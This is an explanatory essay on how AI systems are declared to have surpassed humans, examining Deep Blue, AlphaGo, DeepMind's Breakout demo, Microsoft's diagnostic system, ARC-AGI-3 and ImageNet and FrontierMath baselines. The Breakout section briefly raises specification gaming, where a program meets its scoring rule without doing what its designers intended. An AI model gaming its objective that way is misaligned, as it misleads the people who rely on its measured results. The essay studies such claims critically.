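# How AI systems are declared to have surpassed humans: the criteria, the referees and the consequences

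## What a claim to have surpassed humans consists of

A surpassing claim is a public statement that a machine does a stated task better than some stated humans. The best-known early case dates from 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Companies and researchers have since made such claims about quiz shows, Go, video games, mathematics competitions and medical diagnosis, and in November 2026 about a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859. The announcements usually reach the public as a single sentence with a winning score, which leaves out most of the information needed to interpret that score.

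### One announcement and its six parts

In mid-2025 Microsoft published a blog post about its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. Fortune (2025) repeated the central claim that the system diagnosed cases four times as accurately as physicians. That sentence omits which cases were used, which physicians took part, what help each side had, what counted as a correct diagnosis and who decided whether a diagnosis was correct. These details correspond to five parts of every claim to have surpassed humans, whether or not they are stated: the task, the humans compared, the conditions, the measure and the referee (the person or body that decides whether a result counts). The sixth part is the audience, because the same result is described differently to different people.

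Microsoft's technical paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), supplies most of the missing details. The team took 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 in a series of diagnostic puzzles, and turned each into a dialogue. The player, human or machine, reads two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to one diagnosis. The answers range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumour. The team describes the cases as diagnostically challenging, so they do not represent what an ordinary practice sees.

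The humans were physicians from the United States and the United Kingdom with a median of 12 years' experience, and on average they got 20% of the cases right. The paper calls them generalists. Hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists or teams, but the comparison included neither, as UA.News notes in *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report on a later version of the study.

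Both sides got their information from a "Gatekeeper", a language model that held the full case file and was told to release only what the player asked for. If a player ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the Gatekeeper invented a plausible result. (Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic.) The machine side consisted of a model plus a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. The harness, MAI-DxO, prompts one model to play five doctors with different jobs, such as arguing against the leading diagnosis or objecting to expensive tests. OpenAI's model o3 scored 78.6% without the harness, at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. With the harness it scored 79.9% at $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184 in the most accurate setting. Most of the lead over the doctors therefore came from OpenAI's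 model, and Microsoft's harness mainly saved money.

The headline measure was the share of cases in which the diagnosis scored at least four points out of five. A four means that the player named the core disease and that treatment would stay largely the same. The second measure was cost, and the choice between the two can change the winner. Without the harness, o3 reached four points almost four times as often as the physicians, but its cost per case was far higher than the $2,963 they spent.

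Nori and colleagues had o3, the model inside the winning system, grade every diagnosis against a scale written by physicians. To check the grading, physicians also graded 56 of the machine's diagnoses and 56 of the humans'. Agreement between o3 and the physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on the machine's answers and 0.87 on the humans'. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought o3 had graded too strictly. This gives no reason to suspect that the grading favoured the machine, but the physicians who checked it worked for Microsoft, the company that made the claim.

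In October 2026 *Science* published a later version of the study, and publications described the result in different ways. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) used the strongest term, "superintelligence", in its title. Revell's (2026) article for Fox Business, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, kept the qualifier "generalist". The headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* said the tool outperformed "real doctors", but the article warned that the study used simulations and no real consultations.

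According to IBTimes UK, the system now scored 83.2% on the 304 journal cases, and the generalists, who could consult reference works, scored 36.1%. The system's score was still within its 2025 range, but the human score had risen by 16 points, so the system went from "four times as accurate" to a little more than twice as accurate.

### Five arenas

Most claims that an AI system has surpassed humans come from one of five kinds of event. The format of each kind determines some of the claim's six parts, and the claimant decides the others.

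The oldest of the well-known forms is the match against a champion. The rules of the game define the task and the measure of success, and the human opponent is a specific person. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go player Lee Sedol by four games to one. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, explains why this impressed people who had already watched a computer win at chess. A Go player may have up to 361 points on which to place a stone, against about 38 options per move in chess, so the brute-force search that Deep Blue had used for chess could not work. AlphaGo combined a more selective search with neural networks that had learned first from records of human games and then from thousands of games against itself. Lee was ranked second in the world at the time, so few people could object that DeepMind had picked a weak opponent. The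 match format specifies much less about the conditions, such as how much practice or computing power each side may use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A claim that a system has surpassed humans also requires a human baseline, the human score with which the system's score is compared. The humans may have taken the test long before the system did, and under different rules. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation that tests how efficiently a player learns new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026. Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human solvers. It achieved those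 results with a harness called the Provider Adapter. With the foundation's neutral Standard harness, it scored 62.7%.

In an examination or contest, a machine sits a test that people wrote for other people, so a marking scheme and a population of human candidates already exist. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for teenagers, became a popular test of this kind. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, dates the turning point to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began to do extremely well on it. The humans whom o3 overtook there were gifted school pupils, but Wang holds that the hardest problems in the competition take more sheer intellect than everyday engineering or business work.

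Some tasks, such as holding a conversation or writing a poem, have no answer key, so claimants turn to blind judgement, in which judges compare human and machine work without knowing which is which. The classic design is the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell them apart. Because this method measures what the judges believe, the claim depends on who the judges are as well as on who the competitors are.

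The last arena is open problems, which need no human baseline because everyone who tried them before has failed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and said he had found it with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean confirms that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes, a human still has to make sure that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

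According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers checked Alpöge's theorem within a day. They compared it with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics whose wording had already been vetted by experts. Two independent tools found the statements identical, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

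The task, the measure and the referee are unusually well defined in this case, but the competitor is harder to identify. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge steered the model and has disclosed neither his prompts nor how much computing he used. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The result he announced was the work of a person and a machine together, so it does not by itself show that AI has surpassed mathematicians.

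### General intelligence and two kinds of singularity

The claims described so far each concern a specific task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine at or above human level across most cognitive tasks, though organizations define it differently. A declaration of AGI therefore compares a machine with humans on nearly everything, which no single test can cover. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model". The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark had supplied the most striking score, said that a perfect result on it would not prove AGI, as Live Science reports.

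"Singularity" has two senses that are easily confused. In *Remaking Intelligence?*, the sociologist Philippe Sormani (2022) uses "singularity moment" for the point at which a demonstration shows a program surpassing human play. He examines how one such demonstration, of a DeepMind program for the Atari video game Breakout, persuades people. There can be any number of these moments, each with a date and an audience. The technological singularity would be a single break in history, a supposed point after which machine-driven progress outruns human prediction or control.

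The reaction to the Riemann proof shows how quickly people can move from the first sense to the second. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Musk, who owns an AI company, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that machines still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. Neither man disputed the mathematics. Using a proof checker to establish that the theorem holds can confirm that something remarkable happened on a particular day in November, but it does not help settle whether history has passed a point of no return.

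### Announcements from 1997 to 2026

"None named" in the fifth column means that the account cited beside it names no outside checker.

| Year | Task | Claimed result | Who announced it | Who checked it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue beat the world champion | IBM | Public match | Hsu |
| 2011 | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Watson beat human contestants | IBM | Televised contest | Hsu |
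| 2015 | Atari video games, including Breakout | "Human-level control"; "superhuman level" in a film of 2017 | DeepMind | Peer reviewers for *Nature* | Sormani |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | DeepMind | Public match | Hsu |
| 2019 | The strategy game StarCraft II | AlphaStar beat top players | DeepMind | None named | Hsu |
| 2024 | American Invitational Mathematics Examination | o3 did extremely well | OpenAI | None named | Business Today |
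| 2025 | Diagnosis of 304 journal cases | 80–85.5%, physicians 20% | Microsoft | The model o3; Microsoft's physicians on a sample | Nori and colleagues |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% (62.7% on the Standard harness) | OpenAI | ARC Prize Foundation | Live Science |
| 2026 | A forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow | AI agents resolved it | OpenAI | None named | Hindustan Times |
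| 2026 | Diagnosis of the same 304 cases | 83.2%, generalists 36.1% | Microsoft | Peer reviewers for *Science* | IBTimes UK |
| 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Proof found with Claude | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Lean and Mathlib communities | Lean and Mathlib communities |

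## How a demonstration is staged as a turning point

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, and became the first program to defeat a professional. Most people instead remember its victory five months later over Lee Sedol, which over 200 million people watched, according to Google Arts & Culture. Lee was the stronger opponent, which partly explains why that match is better remembered. Several sociologists have looked for the rest of the explanation in the staging: who spoke, what the cameras showed, what the organizers kept out of sight and how viewers learned what the result was supposed to mean.

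### The Breakout film

Sormani based his study of a "singularity moment" on one scene in the 2017 documentary about AlphaGo, in which DeepMind's earlier Breakout program "was shown to surpass human play". The scene demonstrated a result that DeepMind had already reported in *Nature* in 2015. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder and chief executive, presented it again in a lecture at Oxford in 2016, and the documentary brought that lecture to people who do not read computer science. DeepMind was mainly famous for the Breakout program when Google bought the company for £400 million in January 2014, according to the London Review of Books (2016).

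In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks at the top, and earns points for each brick the ball knocks out. DeepMind trained its program by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that raise its score.

Sormani transcribed the scene shot by shot, with picture and sound in separate columns. He starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that an announcement only works in suitable circumstances, and describes how the film-makers arrange those circumstances before the program appears. Hassabis recalls a childhood of board games and describes the computer as a "magical device" that could extend the mind. He then takes a taxi to the lecture, and viewers hear him begin to speak while they still see him on the way, directly connecting his life story to DeepMind's research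 programme. By the time the program plays, viewers know Hassabis as a former child prodigy lecturing at a famous university.

The scene then follows a pattern that the sociologist Douglas Maynard found in everyday conversation. People who bring news usually announce it, wait for a response, elaborate and end with an assessment. Two speakers share these steps in conversation, but the film-makers spread them over a series of shots. Hassabis announces that he is going to show some videos of "the agent system, the AI". The camera shows a man in the audience paying close attention, which serves as the response. Hassabis elaborates that the system has to learn everything for itself, and that after 300 games it plays about as well as any human can. With more training it does an "amazing thing". It digs a tunnel through the side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks and destroys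 them from there. A close-up shows the tunnel and the audience laughs. Hassabis gives the assessment himself, joking about how poorly his own developers play Breakout and then speaking of the program's "potential for general AI".

Sormani uses two borrowed concepts to explain why this persuades. Joseph Lampel, who studied product demonstrations, wrote in 2001 of "commitment evaluation routines", which are ways of presenting a technology that direct attention to its achievements and future and away from its problems and limitations. Viewers then judge how far the technology might go and have little occasion to ask what exactly it has done. "Enchanted determinism", a term that Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford introduced in 2020, describes the paradox that people credit a machine learning system with magical or inexplicable powers just when it succeeds by a determinate mathematical procedure.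 The Breakout scene presents a program that adjusts itself to raise a score as an agent that makes an amazing discovery. Sormani adds that particular people produce such enchantment on a particular occasion, rather than the technology producing it on its own, and that an observer can describe how they do it.

To find out what the Breakout demonstration depended on, Sormani considers three re-enactments of it. The method comes from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who restaged Galileo's inclined-plane experiment to learn what would make it fail, and so what Galileo must have taken care to prevent.

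The first predates the demonstration. In *Pilgrim in the Microworld* (1983), the ethnographer David Sudnow described spending long hours learning Breakout at home and in arcades. He wrote that the overall goal is to remove the entire wall, but the "immediate object" is to chip through to the open space behind it, because the ball then rebounds rapidly between the bricks and the far side. Even after he became good at the game, Sudnow often failed to finish because, with only a few bricks left, the ball could fall into a fixed path that never touched them.

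For the second, Sormani played Hassabis. He redrew the conference poster that had stood beside Hassabis, found classical music for the lecture and delivered it online, using the transcript as a script and holding a laptop up to the camera to show the program. He had constant trouble matching what he said to what he showed, which made him notice how much the film depends on editing to match the two. The quick cuts between wide shots and close-ups also made it easy to overlook that the audience at Oxford seemed to be all men.

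The third took place in a museum of cultural anthropology, where an exhibition on AI included a Breakout station. Visitors watched the program improve and then tried the game themselves with a slow joystick. The program looked quick and sure partly because the joystick made visitors clumsy. This is a fair criticism of the exhibit, but it doesn't apply to DeepMind's own tests, since Sormani does not suggest that the company's human players had a slow joystick.

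Sudnow's book shows that people playing Breakout ordinarily start by aiming for the tunnel that Hassabis presents as the program's final discovery. His presentation also replaces the goal of clearing the wall with the easier one of breaking through it, and viewers never learn whether the program could finish the game.

The main point of Hassabis's talk was that the program learned on its own, and Sudnow's account does not weaken that claim. A beginner who works out a standard opening without help has still worked it out. The account does undermine the impression, encouraged by the joke about the developers, that the program had found something people did not know. If the tunnel was familiar, the word "superhuman" has to rest on how well the program scored, which a viewer cannot judge from the tunnel.

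Sormani also tentatively raises the possibility of "specification gaming", in which a program satisfies the scoring rule without doing what its designers wanted. The tunnel might maximize points but leave the wall unfinished. He concedes that a high score may have been what DeepMind wanted. Scoring points and clearing the wall are also closely related aims, because the game awards points for removing bricks.

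### Deep Blue and the people around it

A match against a champion is harder to control than a film, whose makers can choose their shots afterwards, because a match has rules and an opponent who wants to win. But IBM controlled much of the chess match that became the model for later contests. It built the computer, supplied the people who moved its pieces, kept its records and covered the games on its own website. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, the games took place in a small television studio on the 35th floor of a Manhattan skyscraper, chess fans watched from a nearby auditorium, and IBM wanted the publicity to sell computers.

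*IBM's Chess Players* (Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 2008) examines both matches between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Kasparov lost the opening game, the first time a machine had beaten a reigning world champion at the normal pace of play, but he won the match by four points to two. In May 1997 he played a stronger version in New York. He won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth he blundered early and resigned after 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½ to 2½.

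The press billed both matches as a human against a machine, which Bloomfield and Vurdubakis argue left out the people on the machine's side. IBM's scientists took turns sitting opposite Kasparov, and the rules let them offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting the computer. In the fifth game of 1996, Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves. Deep Blue could not answer the offer, and its operator refused it "in the interests of science". The machine then played a series of weak moves and Kasparov won. One of IBM's scientists later blamed the refusal on human error.

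People had shaped Deep Blue's play before its 1997 games against Kasparov started. Nick de Firmian, a grandmaster who worked for IBM, wrote that he had set the opening moves for both of the computer's wins. In his account, it came out of the opening with a large advantage "before it even began to 'think'". IBM's team also acknowledged that it had improved its ability to adjust the program between games, so Kasparov could not assume that a weakness he found in one game would remain in the next.

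The dispute over cheating began with the second game, which Deep Blue played in a style that spectators did not expect from a computer. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, quoted in Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018), reported that grandmasters would have taken the machine for one of the great human players. According to the blog post *Some questions after move 37* (2016), on blay.se, Kasparov could not believe that a computer had chosen the 36th move. His team asked to see printouts of the machine's calculations. IBM refused to release them before the end of the match. After the question had gone to the appeals board, IBM agreed to give the printouts for the second game to an independent computer scientist, Ken Thompson. According to a book co-written by a member of Kasparov's team, Thompson had still not received them during the third game. Its authors also complain that IBM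 had secretly recruited De Firmian and another grandmaster. They were hardly neutral, but IBM's own rules and statements confirm much of the human involvement that Bloomfield and Vurdubakis describe.

The suspicion was two centuries old. In the 1780s Wolfgang von Kempelen toured Europe with the Turk, a chess-playing automaton that beat most of its opponents. The mathematician Robert Willis later showed from its measurements that a full-sized person could hide inside. Many people who saw the Turk play had assumed there had to be a trick, and Kasparov reasoned the same way about Deep Blue. None of these accounts establishes that anyone chose a move for Deep Blue during a game.

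Distillations traces Kasparov's suspicion to a different move, an odd sacrifice in the first game that looked to him like human desperation. Long afterwards, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained that the move was a glitch: the program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard made it play one at random. Seeing a record of the calculation that evening could have spared Kasparov a week of wondering whether he faced a cheat or a creative machine.

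After his defeat, Kasparov demanded another match and offered to stake his world title on it. The match never took place, and IBM reportedly dismantled the machine. The company's victory stood, with no chance for doubters to test the same machine again.

### Move 37 and the hand that played it

DeepMind's match against Lee Sedol produced no comparable scandal, although its organizers also decided what the public would see. Marres and Sormani (2023), in *Testing 'AI'*, list some of what they left out. The broadcast showed the playing room and the commentators' room, but not the control room or the computers running AlphaGo. In the documentary, the person in charge of public relations says that a laptop has to be hidden and puts it under the players' table. When Hassabis phones Lee to invite him to play, the whiteboard behind Hassabis is covered with plans for the event. DeepMind cooperated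 with the film, which suggests that nobody regarded these details as secret, only as separate from the contest the audience had come to watch.

The audience saw two men at a Go board: Lee and Aja Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer, who placed the program's stones. In the second game Huang put down move 37, which became the best-known move of the match. In *Interfacing AlphaGo* (2023), Sormani analyses how it reached the public. The English-language commentary on the move began with an "ooh", a sound people use to show that they have just received news. As Marres and Sormani describe the scene, the commentator Michael Redmond, a top professional, was arguing against any move on that part of the board when AlphaGo's stone appeared there. He and his colleague then had to make sense of it on air. Most viewers could not have judged the move themselves, but they could tell that it had surprised an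 expert.

Sormani concludes in this later paper that reports of AlphaGo's "superhuman intelligence" depended on this human work while hiding it. People had to place the program's stones on the board and present its moves as an event.

He also replayed the move himself and, as an amateur, found it powerful in thoroughly traditional terms, such as those of Kajiwara's 1979 Go manual *Direction of Play*. The commentators had hesitantly described the move in similar terms during the game. DeepMind was bolder and at first wrote on its website that AlphaGo had "somehow taught the world completely new knowledge". The company has since changed that sentence. On another page, DeepMind credits the program with inspiring players to try new moves, "often re-evaluating centuries of inherited knowledge in the process".

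This comparison is weaker than the one with Sudnow's book. Breakout players openly pursued the tunnel, whereas Kajiwara's manual supplies general principles that can make sense of move 37 after somebody has played it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports AlphaGo's calculation that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. The figure comes from DeepMind's own program, but that program had learned from records of human games, so it is better evidence of how unusual the move was than an amateur's impression after the fact. Still, a very rare move can be intelligible to someone who knows the old manuals. The phrase "completely new knowledge" implies more than rarity, and Sormani's doubt about that seems right.

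In both matches, a person made the computer's moves on the board. Kasparov suspected human help because one of Deep Blue's moves looked too human for a computer. In Seoul, no one suspected the man who placed AlphaGo's stones, because move 37 looked too strange for a person to have chosen. The post on blay.se points out that an accusation like Kasparov's would have been absurd there, since no human observer understood why AlphaGo had played the move.

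### Two companies, two stories

In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) draws on press reports, books, broadcasts and documentaries to compare how IBM and DeepMind described their machines to the public. In his reading, IBM and the broadcasters presented the chess match as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike machine, and emphasized its hardware. DeepMind and the media presented the Go match as a fruitful cooperation with transparent software that was unlike a human, and emphasized beauty and trust instead of conflict. Bory argues that companies combine such stories with games and spectacle to promote what is new in their products, and that the stories can affect how readily people accept AI in everyday life.

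Bory's contrast is useful but a little too neat. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis quote IBM's website for the 1996 match, which said the match was "not about competition between people and machines". IBM also promised that the technology would help with weather forecasts and drug research. The language of combat came largely from newspapers and from Kasparov, who accepted the role of humanity's defender. Not everyone found Deep Blue humanlike, and Kasparov called it "an alien opponent" after the second game. DeepMind's transparency was also limited, because the computers were off camera and a laptop was under the table. Bory's categories describe the stories that circulated about the machines, which did not always match the arrangements in the room.

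Werner Binder, another sociologist, called AlphaGo's breakthrough a "social drama" in the title of a 2021 chapter. In *Technology as (Dis-)Enchantment*, Binder (2024) classifies the plots of such dramas. Some stories enchant a technology by treating it as extraordinary, and others disenchant it by treating it as ordinary machinery. He then divides the enchanting stories by whether they treat the technology as pure or impure, a distinction he takes from Émile Durkheim's sociology of religion. He uses this distinction to explain why the same technology inspires both utopian and dystopian stories.

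Binder found that the main storyline about AlphaGo grew out of the games themselves, audiences' expectations and the images of AI they already shared, so DeepMind could not dictate it alone. For example, Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which amazed audiences as AlphaGo's play had earlier in the match. People soon named the move the "Touch of God", and the London Review of Books described it as a moment of "apparently inexplicable intuition".

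Binder's scheme also covers work like Sormani's. Binder observes that critical studies of AI tend to tell disenchanted stories, in which the researcher uncovers the people and interests behind the marvel. He treats these stories as another genre that sociologists should explain, along with the enchanted ones. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, objects more strongly. He uses AlphaGo as one example in arguing against critics who, in his view, have decided that systems based on deep learning are not intelligent at all. His title refers to the tendency to stop calling a task a mark of intelligence once a machine can do it. Sormani is more careful than these critics, but a reader could easily conclude from his paper that showing how a demonstration was staged refutes it.

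Later developments can also change how a turning point is understood. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, an IBM executive declared that the Information Age had "finally begun". Twenty-five years later, an article on the history site Bunk described the victory as "a kind of death knell" for the laborious hand-coding of intelligence, which neural networks, the technology behind AlphaGo, were about to replace.

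### What staging can and cannot explain

An obvious objection to all this work is that it explains why people believed a result but not whether the result was true. DeepMind published the Breakout program's performance in a peer-reviewed journal before the film existed. AlphaGo won four games out of five with or without the taxi, the lecture hall and the "ooh", and the games are on record for anyone to replay.

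Sormani accepts the point as far as the scores are concerned. In a note to his Breakout study, he writes that he is analysing how the film discourages critical evaluation, not the evidence in the *Nature* paper. But he replies that the film goes well beyond that evidence. It moves from a score in one game to "superhuman" play, then to the discovery of an optimal strategy, and finally to a potential for general AI. The film relies on staging for these steps because the score alone does not support them. He also quotes a criticism from Johannes Bruder that does not depend on disputing the scores, which is that such a test treats the player imagined by the designers of a 1980s video game as a model of intelligence in general.

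Bloomfield and Vurdubakis also question who won. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that Deep Blue deserved the credit for its victories. We might congratulate the IBM team, he wrote, just as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers, but it was Kasparov who beat Deep Blue in 1996. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis answer that human and machine were never so separate. IBM's people decided about draws and resignations and changed the program between games, while Kasparov analysed Deep Blue's play with three computers in his hotel suite. They conclude that intelligence depends crucially on what the operators do and is not located inside the machine.

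If both contestants had help, this reply is right that "human against machine" was a poor description of the match. It is less effective against Dennett, because such help does not show that the operators supplied the machine's chess. They could resign a lost position or agree to a draw, but they could not perform the search of 200 million positions a second on which the machine's play depended.

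Some of what the organizers left out of sight could have changed the score, so the sociologists' work bears on whether a claim is true. Sormani separates critical circumstances from incidental ones, but by "critical" he means necessary for delivering the news convincingly. Anyone who wants to check the claim has to sort the same circumstances by whether they could have changed the result. The opening moves that De Firmian prepared, the adjustments between games and the withheld printouts could have done so, unlike the Oxford lecture hall or the place where DeepMind put its laptop.

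How a machine is presented can affect how its opponent plays. Kasparov resigned the second game of the 1997 match in a position that later analysis showed he could have drawn, because Deep Blue's last move had been a mistake. Resigning lost him half a point in a match that he lost by one. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis cite the explanation that he trusted the computer's famous powers of calculation and assumed it had left him no escape. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, suspected that the pressure not to lose to a computer overwhelmed Kasparov and his successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in later matches, which they only drew against programs that most commentators thought inferior. Both explanations are guesses about the players' states of mind.

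Other evidence besides the broadcast from Seoul supports AlphaGo's reputation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research in which a program similar to AlphaGo's successor chose its own move in each position from 300 years of human matches. Human moves matched the program's more often over time, with a steep rise from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. This suggests, but does not prove, that players have been copying the machines. If they have, they were acting on how the programs helped them in their own games, rather than on Redmond's surprise.

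## Which humans the machine is compared with

AlphaGo beat a named opponent, Lee Sedol, but benchmark results usually compare a system with a number called the human baseline, and headlines rarely mention the people whose performance it is based on.

Researchers who build a baseline decide whom to recruit, how many people to test, and how to train and pay them. They also choose how to combine everyone's answers into a single score, and there are several ways to do it. Suppose ten people attempt ten problems, and each solves one that nobody else solves. The average person scores 10%, and so does the best. If the researchers count a problem as solved when anyone solved it, the group scores 100%. If they take a majority vote on each answer, the group probably scores zero. A machine that solved half the problems would beat the average person, the best person and the majority vote, but would score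 only half as much as the group does when any member's correct answer counts.

### One annotator and 1,500 pictures

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, each labeled with the object it shows. From 2010 its organizers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each picture and made an error only if none matched the label. The winning program's error rate, called top-5 error, was 28.2% in 2010 and 6.7% in 2014.

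*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports how well people labelled the challenge's pictures. Untrained people struggled because they did not know which categories existed, so the team relied on two people who had practised. The first practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute, with 13 sample pictures beside each category name. This annotator missed 5.1%, while GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, missed 6.8% of the same pictures.

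In February 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% on the ImageNet contest. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) called it the first result to surpass human-level performance on the contest, and its subtitle repeated the claim. The paper also stated that the human figure came from one trained annotator's work on 1,500 pictures, and warned that the result did not mean machines saw better than people in general.

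The standard error shows how much the annotator's 5.1% error rate might have varied with a different random sample of pictures. It is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. The machine's lead was 0.16 points, less than a third of the standard error. The annotator missed about 76 pictures, and would have missed 74 at the machine's error rate. Russakovsky and colleagues thought that about five of the 1,500 official labels were wrong.

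This calculation accounts for which pictures the annotator happened to see, but not for differences between annotators. The second annotator, who had practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and missed 12.0%. Nearly half of those errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. Of the 204 pictures that both people labelled, 2.4% were missed by both and 4.9% by GoogLeNet.

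If the organizers had used the second annotator as the human baseline, machines would have surpassed humans in 2013, when the best program trained only on the contest's own data had an error rate of 11.7%. Machines would not have beaten the two annotators' combined figure until 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). These dates are rough because the samples are small, but the choice of baseline moves the supposed turning point by about four years.

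He and colleagues reached an error of 4.94% by combining six neural networks, and compared this with the score of one person working alone. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on a separate set of pictures.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* still gives the error rate of "a trained human" as about 5%, and credits ResNet, which won the 2015 ImageNet contest with 3.57%, as the first program to beat it. Kaiming He and colleagues had already announced that an earlier program did so. ResNet has the stronger statistical claim, because its error falls outside the annotator's confidence interval, but the comparison is still with only one person.

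Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year on a better comparison for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They first changed the scoring rule. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program allowed five guesses can name them all and be certain of a point for any turtle. With only one guess, a program can lose the point for correctly naming a desk in a picture whose official label is "keyboard". The team therefore allowed one guess but accepted any correct answer, after reviewing the predictions of 72 models on some 40,000 pictures. About 18% of the pictures they checked from ImageNet's validation set had more than one correct label.

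Five people trained with a labelling guide that grew to 400 pages, and labelled 2,000 new pictures over 28 days. They scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the half that came from ImageNet, where the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%. Shankar and colleagues calculated that their labellers were 3% to 9% better than the models of early 2015, when the first superhuman claims appeared. On this evidence, the 2015 announcement came about five years too early if the standard is the best of a few well-trained people.

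All five labellers were authors of the study, because the team found it hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 categories. Three of them had also seen the test pictures while preparing the new labels, although they then took a six-month break. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, since the top scorer was one of the two who had not seen the pictures before. But few people are this motivated, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an ordinary person would do.

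The best models have since caught up with those labellers on this measure. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports model accuracy of about 97% under a similar scoring rule, and found that nearly half of the models' supposed mistakes were correct answers. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the validation set and judged about 12% of its original labels incorrect. Labels with that many errors cannot support a verdict based on a difference of a sixth of a percentage point.

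### Eight teams at MIT

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran a competition to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark that then had 300 mathematics problems. The problems ranged from advanced undergraduate exercises to questions that challenge winners of the Fields Medal. About forty people took part at MIT, in eight teams of four or five. Some were specialists, typically with a doctorate or working towards one, and the rest were undergraduates with strong competition records. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet, but not generative AI. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

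The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the strongest system on FrontierMath, solved 22%. Whether it had surpassed the humans depends on how one combines the teams:

| Human baseline | Human score | o4-mini-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Best team | 26% | 22% |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, adjusted to the difficulty of the full benchmark | about 30% | about 37% with the same adjustment, 19% when tested on the full benchmark |
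| At least one team, adjusted in the same way | 52% | as above |

The model solved five problems and the average team solved between four and five, so the model led by less than one problem. Epoch thought that the average underrated the humans, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields in the competition. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it overrates them, because it gives the humans eight attempts and the model only one. Epoch put a fair human score for the competition between these two measures, at 20% to 30%, so it remains unclear whether the model surpassed the humans.

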